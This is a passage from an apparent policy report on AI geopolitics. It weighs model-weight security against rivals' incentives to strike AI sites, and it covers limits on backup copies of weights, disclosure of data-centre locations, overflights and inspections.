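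A capable state would therefore still have options besides missiles, such as turning off the power, blocking equipment or punishing the country in some other way. It would mostly lose the ability to damage one project quietly, repeatedly and without much harm to anyone else.

### A rival that cannot see inside

Rivals also use spying to judge whether a project justifies an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of ways states might manage advanced AI, says that a stable balance of sabotage threats requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to do enough damage to it. Strict protection against theft reduces both what a rival can see and how much damage it can do.

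Satellites can show how large a campus is, roughly how much heat it gives off and whether it is growing, but not what its chips are doing. According to MIRI, Hendrycks gives thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement as an example of a red line. The building would look much the same from above if its chips were answering customers' questions instead.

Even a good spy could misjudge whether a lab has crossed the line. MIRI points out that AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so there is no single day when the line is crossed. Models can also improve considerably after their main training, in ways their own developers don't fully foresee, and a foreign government has to work from second-hand reports of what those developers think.

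Labs would need SL5 most when they are close to automating their own research, which is also when they approach Hendrycks's red line. If labs adopt SL5 as planned, they will shut out foreign spies just when rivals most need to know what is happening inside the labs.

A rival needs much less information than a thief, however. An employee can let slip at dinner that work has started, and no air gap or limit on outgoing data will prevent that. Only measures that govern people, such as vetting and keeping teams apart, make such leaks less likely, and they did not keep the Soviet Union from learning about the atomic bomb. A lab that concentrated on guarding its weights and was less strict about conversation might prevent the theft of its model while still giving rivals a fair idea of its progress. But it would also lose some research secrets, and overheard remarks are weak evidence on which to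 base a missile strike.

Inspections could give a rival better evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that data centre inspections and ways of checking where chips are will eventually supplement spying. The SL5 rules would not obviously prevent inspections, since they allow escorted visitors into the secure rooms. An inspector could in principle learn what kind of work a site did without getting near the weights.

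Getting the other side to agree is harder. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. The objection is weaker while labs are easy to spy on, because a rival can base its threats on what its spies report. Governments that want inspections would therefore do better to negotiate them before the labs adopt SL5.

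## If rivals cannot steal the weights, are they more likely to strike?

If China could copy an American model soon after it was finished, it would have less reason to bomb the data centre that trained it. But if security made copying impossible, it might have to choose between striking and falling behind for good. On this view, preventing theft makes war more likely.

Securing the weights makes a strike more likely if the rival has enough chips to use a stolen model and is close to undecided about attacking. It has little effect on other rivals. Theft can also make a strike more likely, because a leader whose best model has just been stolen may want to attack the thief.

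### Attacking before it is too late

In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of this reasoning from the nuclear age, neither of which led to an attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. In the early 1960s, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

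In both cases the country that was ahead would have attacked, whereas the safety-valve argument concerns a country that is behind. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that if America were on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider whether to accept defeat or do something drastic, such as striking American data centres. He adds that the same situation could also lead to a deal.

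*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains when fears of this kind lead to war. It argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that a state chooses to start. If everyone can see the programme, the threat of attack deters the state from starting it, and there is no war. If a state can hide its programme, it may hope to confront its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion alone. The paper illustrates the theory with the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

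They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely it is that the victim was not arming. This is worrying for anyone who wants AI sites sealed against spies but easy to bomb, because an attacker could strike easily while knowing little about its target.

A second line of work is more reassuring. *Peaceful Uncertainty* points out that most models of preventive war assume states know how power will shift, but states must estimate this from past and present strength. Its own model includes this uncertainty and predicts less war. A rival may therefore be less likely to strike if it is unsure how much a new AI system will matter, though not knowing whether the system exists may still alarm it.

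### A worked example

A rival has reason to strike when the harm it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of striking. In symbols, a strike pays if

s × (1 − p) × d × L > K

where

- s is the chance that the strike works
- p is the chance that the rival catches up by theft if it does not strike
- d is the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage if the rival neither strikes nor catches up
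- L is the rival's loss if that happens
- K is the cost of striking, including retaliation

Suppose that s = 0.8, d = 0.3, L = 100 and K = 20. These numbers are invented, and for L and K only the ratio matters. If the rival's chance of catching up by theft, p, is 30 percent, the left side is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 16.8, which is less than 20, so the rival does not strike. If better security cuts p to 5 percent, the left side rises to 22.8 and the rival strikes. The rival strikes whenever p is below one in six.

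Most other numbers give a different result. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Left side if p = 0.3 | Left side if p = 0.05 | Cost of striking | Effect of better security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16.8 | 22.8 | 20 | The rival now strikes |
| Decisive advantage less likely (d = 0.2) | 11.2 | 15.2 | 20 | None: no strike either way |
| Decisive advantage more likely (d = 0.5) | 28.0 | 38.0 | 20 | None: a strike either way |
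| Strike less likely to work (s = 0.5) | 10.5 | 14.3 | 20 | None: no strike either way |
| Strike costs twice as much | 16.8 | 22.8 | 40 | None: no strike either way |

Better security always raises the left side, so the safety-valve argument is right about the direction of the effect. But this changes a rival's decision only if it was already close to striking. If the victim has nuclear weapons, K could be so large that many governments would never get close. Critics of MAIM doubt that any threat to start a war over AI is credible.

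The formula also treats theft and strikes as alternatives, but a rival could do both. If it copied the leader's model and then destroyed the leader's data centre, it would go from level with the leader to ahead. Harris and Harris describe a similar scenario, in which Chinese theft is followed by sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China as a simple game in which cooperation would give both countries the most economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other. If the incentive to sabotage is that strong, a rival may still strike after stealing the model.

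### Copying a model is not catching up

In the formula, p is the chance of catching up, which is smaller than the chance of copying the weights. Suppose security cuts the chance of copying from 60 to 10 percent. If half of successful thefts would let the rival catch up, p falls from 0.3 to 0.05, as in the example. If the rival is so short of chips that only one successful theft in ten would let it catch up, p falls from 0.06 to 0.01. The left side then rises from 22.6 to 23.8, and the rival strikes in either case, because theft gave it little chance of catching up even before security improved.

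Chips may matter more as AI takes over AI research. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that developers with the most computing power could then run more and better automated researchers, which would find ways to use chips more efficiently. A gap in capabilities would then reopen between two countries with the same model if one had more computing power.

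Russia would have trouble running a stolen model on the scale needed to keep up, which weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's worry that it might prefer war if it could no longer sabotage its rivals or steal from them. Losing the ability to sabotage could still matter to Russia, but losing the ability to steal probably matters less. China has more chips, so it has more to lose from better security.

Even if the weights were protected, China could also steal other things. *Against racing to AGI* notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still erase a substantial part of a leader's lead. Research methods are an obvious target because they leak much more easily than weights. A lab that protects its weights well may unintentionally leave p well above zero if it protects its research methods poorly.

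### What a smaller lead does to safety

Leaving model weights open to theft is risky even if it prevents a strike. Every successful theft puts a dangerous model in more hands, and the thief may guard it badly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* lists major terrorist groups, as well as states and competitors, among those who might try to steal powerful models, and warns that malicious use could harm society.

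Theft also shrinks the leader's lead, which the leader might have used to make its systems safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest mathematical version of this argument. In its model, each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works, and if it doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone.

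Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Here e stands for enmity, which runs from 0, if the runner-up doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The two options are equally good when

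s = Δ ÷ e

and the leader can't afford to be any safer than that. With the greatest enmity, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If theft cuts the lead to 0.2, the risk doubles to 80 percent. With half the enmity, the risk would rise from zero to 60 percent.

Using the same model, Armstrong and colleagues find that secrecy reduces the danger, which is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. But teams in the model cannot attack each other. A real rival that knows nothing about the leader's progress may cut fewer corners and still be more inclined to strike on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's theory. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that even without strikes, states compete less when they learn they are far apart but have reason to compete harder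 when they learn they are close.

A more elaborate model partly supports the safety-valve argument. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe let each state decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is weak, the lagging state waits unless it catches up, so theft would increase the shared risk. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it uses the technology early because it is behind, and the shared risk falls when it catches up.

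People in a laboratory game behaved somewhat like that second kind of laggard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development more often. Officials might do the same with far more at stake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that fear of lagging behind could lead them to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI.

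In the worked example, easier theft acts as a safety valve by lowering the leader's chance of a decisive win from 28.5 percent (0.95 × 0.3) to 21 percent (0.7 × 0.3). But suppose it also makes the leader hurry, and that a disaster in the leader's project would hurt the rival as much as defeat would. If hurrying adds more than 7.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, the rival has more reason to strike than when theft was hard.

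### The leader may strike the thief

So far this section has covered only attacks by the country that is behind. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider attacks by either side in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. They conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. If it happens, they think it is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

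This is a serious problem for the safety-valve argument, because theft is one of the quickest ways to end a monopoly. It may therefore provoke the likelier of the two wars while making the other even less likely. *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, quotes RAND researchers as saying that the odds rise if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the first country to get it can expect a long lead. A government that believed this would find losing its lead very hard to accept.

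The leader has less drastic ways to protect a monopoly than war. It can improve its security before anyone steals the model, or restrict chip exports afterwards.

### Theft and war plans in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagine a scenario that includes the dangers of both weight theft and rival strikes. They wrote it after about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but they present it as one of many possible futures. It illustrates the arguments but is not evidence for either of them.

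In the story, Chinese planners in 2026 believe they can steal the weights of the leading American lab's model, but perhaps only once. They pass up the current model to wait for a better one, at the risk that security will improve in the meantime, and steal the next model in February 2027. The American president responds with cyberattacks on China's main AI site, which do little immediate damage because China has already cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries also move military forces around Taiwan.

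By August the Chinese project has improved the stolen model but is advancing at only half the American pace, mainly because it lacks chips. Chinese doves suggest trying harder to steal again, while hawks want action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres if America's lead is threatened.

The doves make the safety-valve argument when they advise stealing so that nobody has to fight. But the theft has gained China only a few months and has already led to retaliation, and the first plan for missile strikes that the story mentions is American.

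The planners' dilemma also suggests that the way a lab improves its security can be dangerous. If rivals know that a lab's weights will be almost impossible to steal six months from now, they have a reason to steal them today. A lab that upgraded quietly, or before it had a model worth a major operation, would give rivals less warning.

### Little evidence either way

Nobody has observed a state choosing between stealing a frontier model and bombing the site that holds it. Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in every game that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes. This suggests that players find theft an obvious move, but it does not suggest that they would have gone to war if they could not steal. Soviet spies shortened America's nuclear monopoly and no war followed, but there might have been no war even if the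 monopoly had lasted longer.

The choice between the two cases therefore depends mostly on assumptions about particular governments. Being able to steal the weights does most to keep a rival from striking if the rival has plenty of chips, believes that a short lead would be decisive and is willing to attack a great power, and if the leader would tolerate the theft. Few of these conditions seem safe to assume together. The case against allowing theft requires only that the thief guards the model poorly, or that the leader hurries or retaliates. On present evidence, the risk of provoking a strike is a weak reason to leave weights easy to steal.

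If securing the weights makes a rival more likely to strike, that is a better reason to offer the rival something in return than to leave the weights easy to steal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries falls within a certain range. Within that range, a leader could give its rival some of what theft would have provided, while choosing what to share and keeping the weights secure.

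## Can states limit backup copies of model weights?

A missile strike on a data centre destroys the chips, but the model survives if its owner has stored a copy elsewhere, such as in a bank vault or an embassy. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on a pocket-sized drive, and the owner can copy it in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second.

States could agree to limit backup copies of model weights, but neither could verify that the other had no extra copies on hidden drives. A threat to disable an AI project therefore has to rely on destroying computing capacity. That threat is fairly strong while the project is still training its model, but much weaker once training is finished.

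### What a strike destroys

Suppose a rival destroys a campus four months into a six-month training run. Operators regularly save the state of a long run in a file called a checkpoint so they can resume after a fault. A checkpoint can be ten or more times as large as the finished weights, because the training software keeps extra numbers for each parameter, but it still fits on a shelf of drives.

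The table shows how long after the strike the state would finish the model. Without the strike, it would have needed two more months. The last row assumes that rebuilding takes fifteen and a half months, the time Colossus 2 took to reach 946 megawatts.

| Computing capacity left | A checkpoint survives | No copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| An idle campus of the same size | 2 months | 6 months |
| A campus a quarter of the size | 8 months | 24 months |
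| None, so the state rebuilds | 17.5 months | 21.5 months |

A state with an idle campus and a checkpoint loses almost no time. If it has a quarter of the capacity, losing the checkpoint delays it by 16 months, because it has to repeat the work slowly. A state with no capacity left waits well over a year whether or not it has the checkpoint.

In that last case the checkpoint may be worthless. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed about every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, the state could train an equally good model from scratch in about seven weeks, less time than the old run had left. Progress on methods might slow, though, since researchers also need chips for their experiments.

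A copy of a finished model is worth more than a copy of an unfinished one. If no copy survives a strike, the state loses the whole training run, although it may still have its staff, code and training data. If a copy survives, the state can use the model at once on any suitable chips it has left. RAND lists only two things that a thief needs to use stolen weights: computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. The owner already knows the architecture, so by that list it needs only computing power.

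Backups therefore give a rival a reason to strike before training ends, but the rival must then decide while knowing less about what the model can do.

### Fewer copies help guards and attackers

Advice on preventing theft favours few copies, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. RAND wants labs at its second security level and above to gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, which it considers a precondition for many other controls. At the third level, a few central locations may hold separate copies for training, research and serving customers, but researchers can't make their own. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, is less strict. It recommends keeping copies on secure servers rather than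 local devices but doesn't limit their number.

Suppose thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing any one copy, and an attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying any one copy. If the copies are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Copies | Thieves get at least one | An attack destroys them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | 14% | 51% |
| 10 | 40% | 11% |

The percentages are invented, and real copies are not independent, since a thief who defeats one lab's security may reach several at once. Still, a lab that deletes spare copies to protect itself from thieves also makes a strike more effective, so a limit on copies could appeal both to people who want to prevent theft and to people who want labs to remain vulnerable to strikes.

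### The backup in the vault

The goals of preventing theft and leaving labs open to strikes would conflict over encrypted backups. A lab can encrypt the weights, lock the drive in a guarded vault with no network connection, and keep the key somewhere else. A thief would need both the drive and the key, so this backup adds little to the risk of theft, but it is also the copy most likely to survive a strike. The security argument for having few copies is therefore strongest for those on working servers, which many people and programs can reach, and weakest for the encrypted backup, which matters most to a rival planning a strike.

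Operators have ordinary reasons to want such a backup, including fires, software failures and accidental deletions. Some of Amazon's customers permanently lost data after the attacks on its Gulf data centres. Thiergart and colleagues list availability, meaning that a lab can use its models when it needs them, among the objectives of their SL5 draft, alongside secrecy and integrity.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues does not yet include the family of controls that covers backups in the US government's security catalogue, but they expect most controls from existing high-security standards to apply as well. The draft already allows weight enclaves at several facilities, so a lab could follow its rules and keep a spare copy a thousand kilometres away.

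If a treaty banned backups, a single fire could destroy a lab's only copy of its best model. Governments would probably have to allow at least one backup, which is enough for a state to restore the model after a strike.

### Declaring a number

The simplest limit would be a declared number of copies. Labs that followed RAND's advice would already have a record of each approved copy, and at the fourth security level the hardware would prevent anyone from editing the logs. A declaration would also make violations easier for insiders to identify and report. For example, an engineer who knew that her government had declared three copies could report a fourth.

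The governments would first have to agree on what counts as a copy. A server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold the trillion-parameter model. If each server draws 15 kilowatts, a site the size of Colossus 2 could run about 63,000 of them, each with the weights in memory. A workable rule would probably have to exclude copies in memory and count only those in long-term storage. It would also have to cover partial copies and less precise ones, which take up half the space. RAND warns that for some model designs, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

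A lab may not know how many copies of its weights it has. RAND's second security level allows untracked copies on the internal network if they meet the same security requirements. At the third level, RAND suggests decoys, such as fake weights on a poorly protected server, that set off an alarm when someone opens them, though many experts doubt that decoys work. Most employees would not know where the decoys were, and an inspector who found one might mistake it for an undeclared copy.

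Even a perfect count would cover only the copies that a state chose to show.

### Naming the storage sites

States could instead agree to keep weights only in named facilities. If these were the data centres that run the models, one strike could destroy both chips and weights. Inspectors would know where to look, and they could help search people for drives as they leave, as careful labs already do to prevent theft.

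Inspectors could confirm what was in a named building, but they couldn't rule out copies elsewhere. A government that wanted to cheat could order the guards at its own building to let a courier take a copy out, or it could make a hidden copy before the agreement took effect.

That last kind of cheating becomes less useful with time. If inspectors watched the site while the lab trained its next two models, the hidden copy would be two generations old. A storage rule might therefore be worth more after several years than when it began, if the searches worked.

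### Dividing the key

A lab can make an encrypted backup safer by dividing the key among several people. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. To let any two of these people recover the key, the lab draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at a height equal to the key, then gives each person a different point on the line. Two points are enough to redraw the line and read off the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. The lab can require three or more people by using a suitable curve instead of a line.

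Thiergart and colleagues suggest split keys, or approval by several people, for sensitive operations on weights, with at least one participant holding the lab's highest clearance. This protects a backup from a single dishonest employee. If the lab makes more key shares than it needs to unlock the backup and keeps them in different cities, it can still recover the model after losing some of the holders.

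Two governments could use the same method to restrain each other. Each would give the other a share that was required to open its own backups. After a strike, the victim could not restore its model unless the attacker agreed. Each government could check beforehand that the share it received was genuine by asking to see it used to open a sample file.

But the owner must have the unencrypted weights, or a key it controls, to run the model. The owner could save a second copy encrypted with a key it had not shared, and the test would still succeed.

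### Tying the weights to chips

The most ambitious limit would make the weights unusable without particular chips. For its fourth security level, RAND recommends encrypting the weights with a key that the chip's protected area generates and never releases. The SL5 draft would also give chips a built-in identity that nobody could forge. A strike that destroyed the data centre's chips would then destroy the model too, because no other chips could read a hidden backup drive.

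This is also the limit a rival could check best. The SL5 draft calls for remote attestation, in which a chip sends signed proof of its identity and of the software it started with. If both governments trusted the chips, a rival could confirm from abroad that the chips were running software that never released the weights. The evidence would be strongest for a model kept inside such chips since training began. For an older model, attestation could not rule out that somebody had copied the weights before they were locked in.

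Chips fail, however, and labs replace them with better ones. A lab would need a way to move its model to new hardware, and it could use the same method to make a backup. RAND has not settled whether the sealed devices it proposed for holding weights should be able to copy those weights to one another.

These protections are also designed to help an owner keep intruders out, but under a treaty the owner would be the suspected cheat, with the chips in its own building and years to work on them. RAND says that capable states can extract information even from physically protected hardware. Better protection may be slow to arrive because new security features for chips take years to develop, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Each government might also suspect that a chip designed in the other's country had a backdoor.

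### Searching for a drive that may not exist

None of the four limits rules out a copy outside the system, and a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that no such copy exists. If a rival believes there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden copy, and that an inspection would have a 10 percent chance of finding it, an inspection that finds nothing should lower the rival's estimate only to 47 percent. Twenty such inspections would lower it to 11 percent if each had an independent chance of finding the copy, but a well-hidden copy would probably escape all twenty.

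A drive costs at most a few hundred dollars, and few people need to know where it is. A military planner would therefore be wise to assume that a backup exists, whatever limits the treaty sets. The owner may want its rival to believe this, since a strike that can't destroy the model is less attractive. The owner could announce the backup without revealing where it is.

A ban would still have some effect, because a defector could expose a violation and a cautious government might decide that a backup was not worth the risk of scandal. That is a reason to include limits on copies in a wider agreement, but the ban would be a poor basis for judging whether a strike would work.

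### Threatening the chips instead

Large numbers of chips are much easier to find than a drive holding model weights, because they need power and cooling equipment. A state also cannot replace them by copying a file. If a rival destroys enough chips, the owner's surviving weights will be of limited use for training a better model or running millions of copies.

But backups mean that a strike has to be larger to be effective. Suppose a country has ten equal campuses and a backup of its model. If a rival destroys the campus that trained the model, the country loses a tenth of its capacity and can continue the project at one of the other nine. Without a backup, that one strike might have set the project back by months. With one, the rival might have to attack many campuses to stop the project, which would look much more like the start of a war. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney make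 a similar objection to MAIM, that a state could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere.

A commenter on Wildeford's article, who speaks for the MAIM paper, accepts that deterrence depends on projects needing vast, centralised computing power. The commenter suggests that if this changed, states that preferred to remain vulnerable might still agree to centralise their chips and disclose the number, location and use of those chips. Such an agreement would be hard to negotiate, but states could check more of it than they could of a limit on copies.

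### When a few servers are enough

Computing capacity is a good target only if its owner needs a lot of it. A state can run one copy of the trillion-parameter model on a single 15-kilowatt server, which would fit in an office basement and be invisible to satellites. A hidden 70-megawatt site could run more than 4,000 copies.

Running a model costs much less than training it. In 2024, RAND cited estimates that training GPT-4 had cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). At that price, $1 million would pay for about 150 billion words. Models that reason at length use far more tokens per answer, but a government could still do a great deal of work with a small site.

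Whether backup copies defeat deterrence depends on what makes the model dangerous. If the owner must run millions of copies to transform its economy or automate its research, a strike on its large data centres still removes most of the advantage. But if running a few hundred copies could find the flaws in a rival's military networks or design a new weapon, the strike would come too late.

Smaller models would make the problem worse. A state could run its backup on fewer chips, which would weaken the threat of a strike, and limits on outgoing data would do less to stop thieves. A rival that expected this would have to act before training ended or threaten something other than the AI project.

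## Should the locations and layouts of AI sites be disclosed?

A government can threaten to destroy the chips a rival's AI project uses, rather than its weights, which are easy to hide. This threat is more stable if both governments know where the chips are and the government making it can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

Telling rivals where the large sites are and how much power they draw would do the owners little harm, since outsiders have already worked out much of it. Floor plans and details of security systems would help thieves but do little for deterrence. Whether to disclose what a lab is training is a harder question, because a rival needs that information to decide whether to strike, and a thief can use it too.

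### Four kinds of information

The table shows what different attackers would gain from each kind of disclosure.

| Information | State planning a strike | Thief | Terrorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a site exists, and where | Essential, but satellites usually provide it | Little | A target he may not have known about |
| External layout and power supply | Points to aim at outside the building | Little | The least protected equipment |
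| Internal layout and security systems | Little for a missile strike, a lot for sabotage | A great deal | A way past the guards, if he wants to get inside |
| What the lab is training there | Whether a strike is worthwhile, and when | When to steal | Little |

A state planning a missile strike needs coordinates, ideally those of the chillers and transformers. A floor plan would be of little use for a strike, but it would help a saboteur inside the building.

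Unlike a rival planning a strike, a thief gets no closer to the weights by knowing the address of a big data centre. But a plan showing the weight enclave, the alarms and the guards' routes could save him months of spying. Knowing what a lab is training would also help him decide when to steal. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese planners expect to succeed only once, so they wait until a better model is ready, and a published training schedule would have told them how long to wait.

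A terrorist group has no satellites, so it would gain more than a state from a site's published address and a photograph of its substation. The risk of disclosure therefore depends on who receives the information. A list that one government gives to another would not help terrorists unless somebody leaked it.

### What anyone can already look up

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a free map of large AI data centres. The map at first covered 13 of the largest American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and Epoch AI (2025) also gave away the satellite images it had commissioned. By September 2026 the map covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

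Epoch AI's researchers need very little information to find a site. Its *Methodology* describes how they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images of the county, and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

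In the United States, the developer of an AI site normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators. Local governments often put the applications online, and these can include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned.

To estimate how much power the computing equipment can use, Epoch AI usually starts from the cooling:

power for computing = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

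The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implied a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

Other estimates are rougher. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's predictions ranged from 77 to 118 percent of that figure. The researchers once misidentified the type of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Errors like these matter to an investor or to anyone checking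 a limit on computing power, but they would make little difference to someone aiming a missile at the site.

The method also works in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 170 megawatts for computing and about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch dated the construction of each building. It inferred that one was operating from its finished structure, the cars outside, and coloured streaks in the image that suggested the fans were turning. If a research group can do this with images it buys, a superpower's intelligence agencies presumably know where the other side's largest campuses are.

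The map still has large gaps. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a possible range of 30 to 78 percent. Sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Even at a well-mapped site, outsiders often cannot tell which company is renting the chips.

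An official declaration would provide the most new information about small sites and about who uses the large ones. Small sites matter because a hidden 70-megawatt data centre could run thousands of copies of a trained model.

### India and Pakistan's yearly lists

On 1 January 2026, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities for the 35th year in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Under an agreement signed in 1988, each country promises not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations. The text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), requires each country to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its sites every January and whenever they change. It does not require either country to disclose the sites' layout, capacity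 or guards, or the work done there.

The exchange has been durable. Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement the only one that India and Pakistan have implemented without fail. The pact also survived the fighting of 7 to 10 May 2025, according to The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other’s nuclear installations*.

But the agreement gives neither government a way to check the other's list. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that the agreement has no compliance measures, that it is unclear which facilities count, and that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete.

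Exchanging lists of coordinates would suit AI sites well, because diplomats could do it without admitting foreigners to laboratories. But governments would have a different incentive than they do with nuclear sites. India lists a reactor to protect it, whereas MAIM requires AI sites to remain open to attack, so a government might leave off the site it most wanted to keep.

Governments could restore some of the incentive to disclose sites by promising not to attack listed sites that only serve ordinary customers and that accept checks. Such a promise may be hard to negotiate, since Pakistan has always refused India's repeated proposals to extend the 1988 agreement to civilian and economic targets. Governments could also agree to treat any large unlisted site as a sign of a secret project. Analysts could then identify suspicious sites by comparing satellite images with the list, even without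 knowing what was inside them.

### Looking from above

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to observe each other's sites in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002 and allowed member states to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. A government had to give 72 hours' notice of a flight, and Congressional Research Service (2016) says this gave the host time to suspend sensitive military activity. The host could not close any area to the flight.

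The treaty also protected the country being observed. *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) limited ordinary cameras to a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres and infrared scanners to no finer than 50 centimetres. It barred the aircraft from recording electronic signals or circling over one point, and it let the observed country put its own monitors on board.

Pictures of about that quality let Epoch AI count the fans on a cooling unit, so flights over AI sites would show their external layout and roughly how much power they use. The United States and China would gain little, because they have their own satellites. Even commercial satellites offer 25-centimetre images, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The flights would be more useful to smaller countries, as they were under the original treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open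 Skies Treaty* explains that those flights let states without satellites take part in the monitoring.

Infrared scanners might add some information, since heat can show whether a hall is in use. A lab with three days' warning could pause a training run but not remove the chillers.

The ban on recording signals during overflights would be worth keeping, since a lab that had paid for radio shielding would not want a foreign receiver overhead, even if the aircraft's other equipment were acceptable.

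Overflights do not show which model a lab is training. The Open Skies treaty, which permits overflights, also depended on goodwill that did not last. In May 2020 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty because of alleged Russian violations, according to the encyclopedia article *Treaty on Open Skies*.

### Inspections that hide as well as show

Somebody has to enter a building to learn what happens inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member state demand an inspection of a suspect site in another. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives inspectors "managed access", which means they can enter, but the host may conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

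The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due in the country and must provide access within 108 hours of their arrival. It gives them a scale map or sketch of every structure on the site. It may then remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. Instead of showing every building, it can ask the inspectors to choose some at random.

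In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it conceals is innocent. It might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

Inspection would work well for checking buildings. An inspector standing in a doorway could confirm that a hall contained chips, estimate how many, and look for rooms missing from the map, without needing to see the alarm controls or touch a server.

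Inspections that leave the computers logged off would work badly for checking models. A chemical company can show that it makes no nerve gas without revealing its manufacturing process. In an AI lab, the evidence an inspector needs is on the computers, because racks training a forbidden model look much like racks serving customers.

The rules on leaving the site have a similar weakness. Inspectors are allowed to check departing vehicles other than private cars, but not people. That may be adequate for drums of chemicals, but an employee could carry a model's weights out on a drive in his pocket.

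A right to inspect may go unused. Governments have accused each other of violating the chemical weapons treaty without requesting an inspection.

### A verifier that answers yes or no

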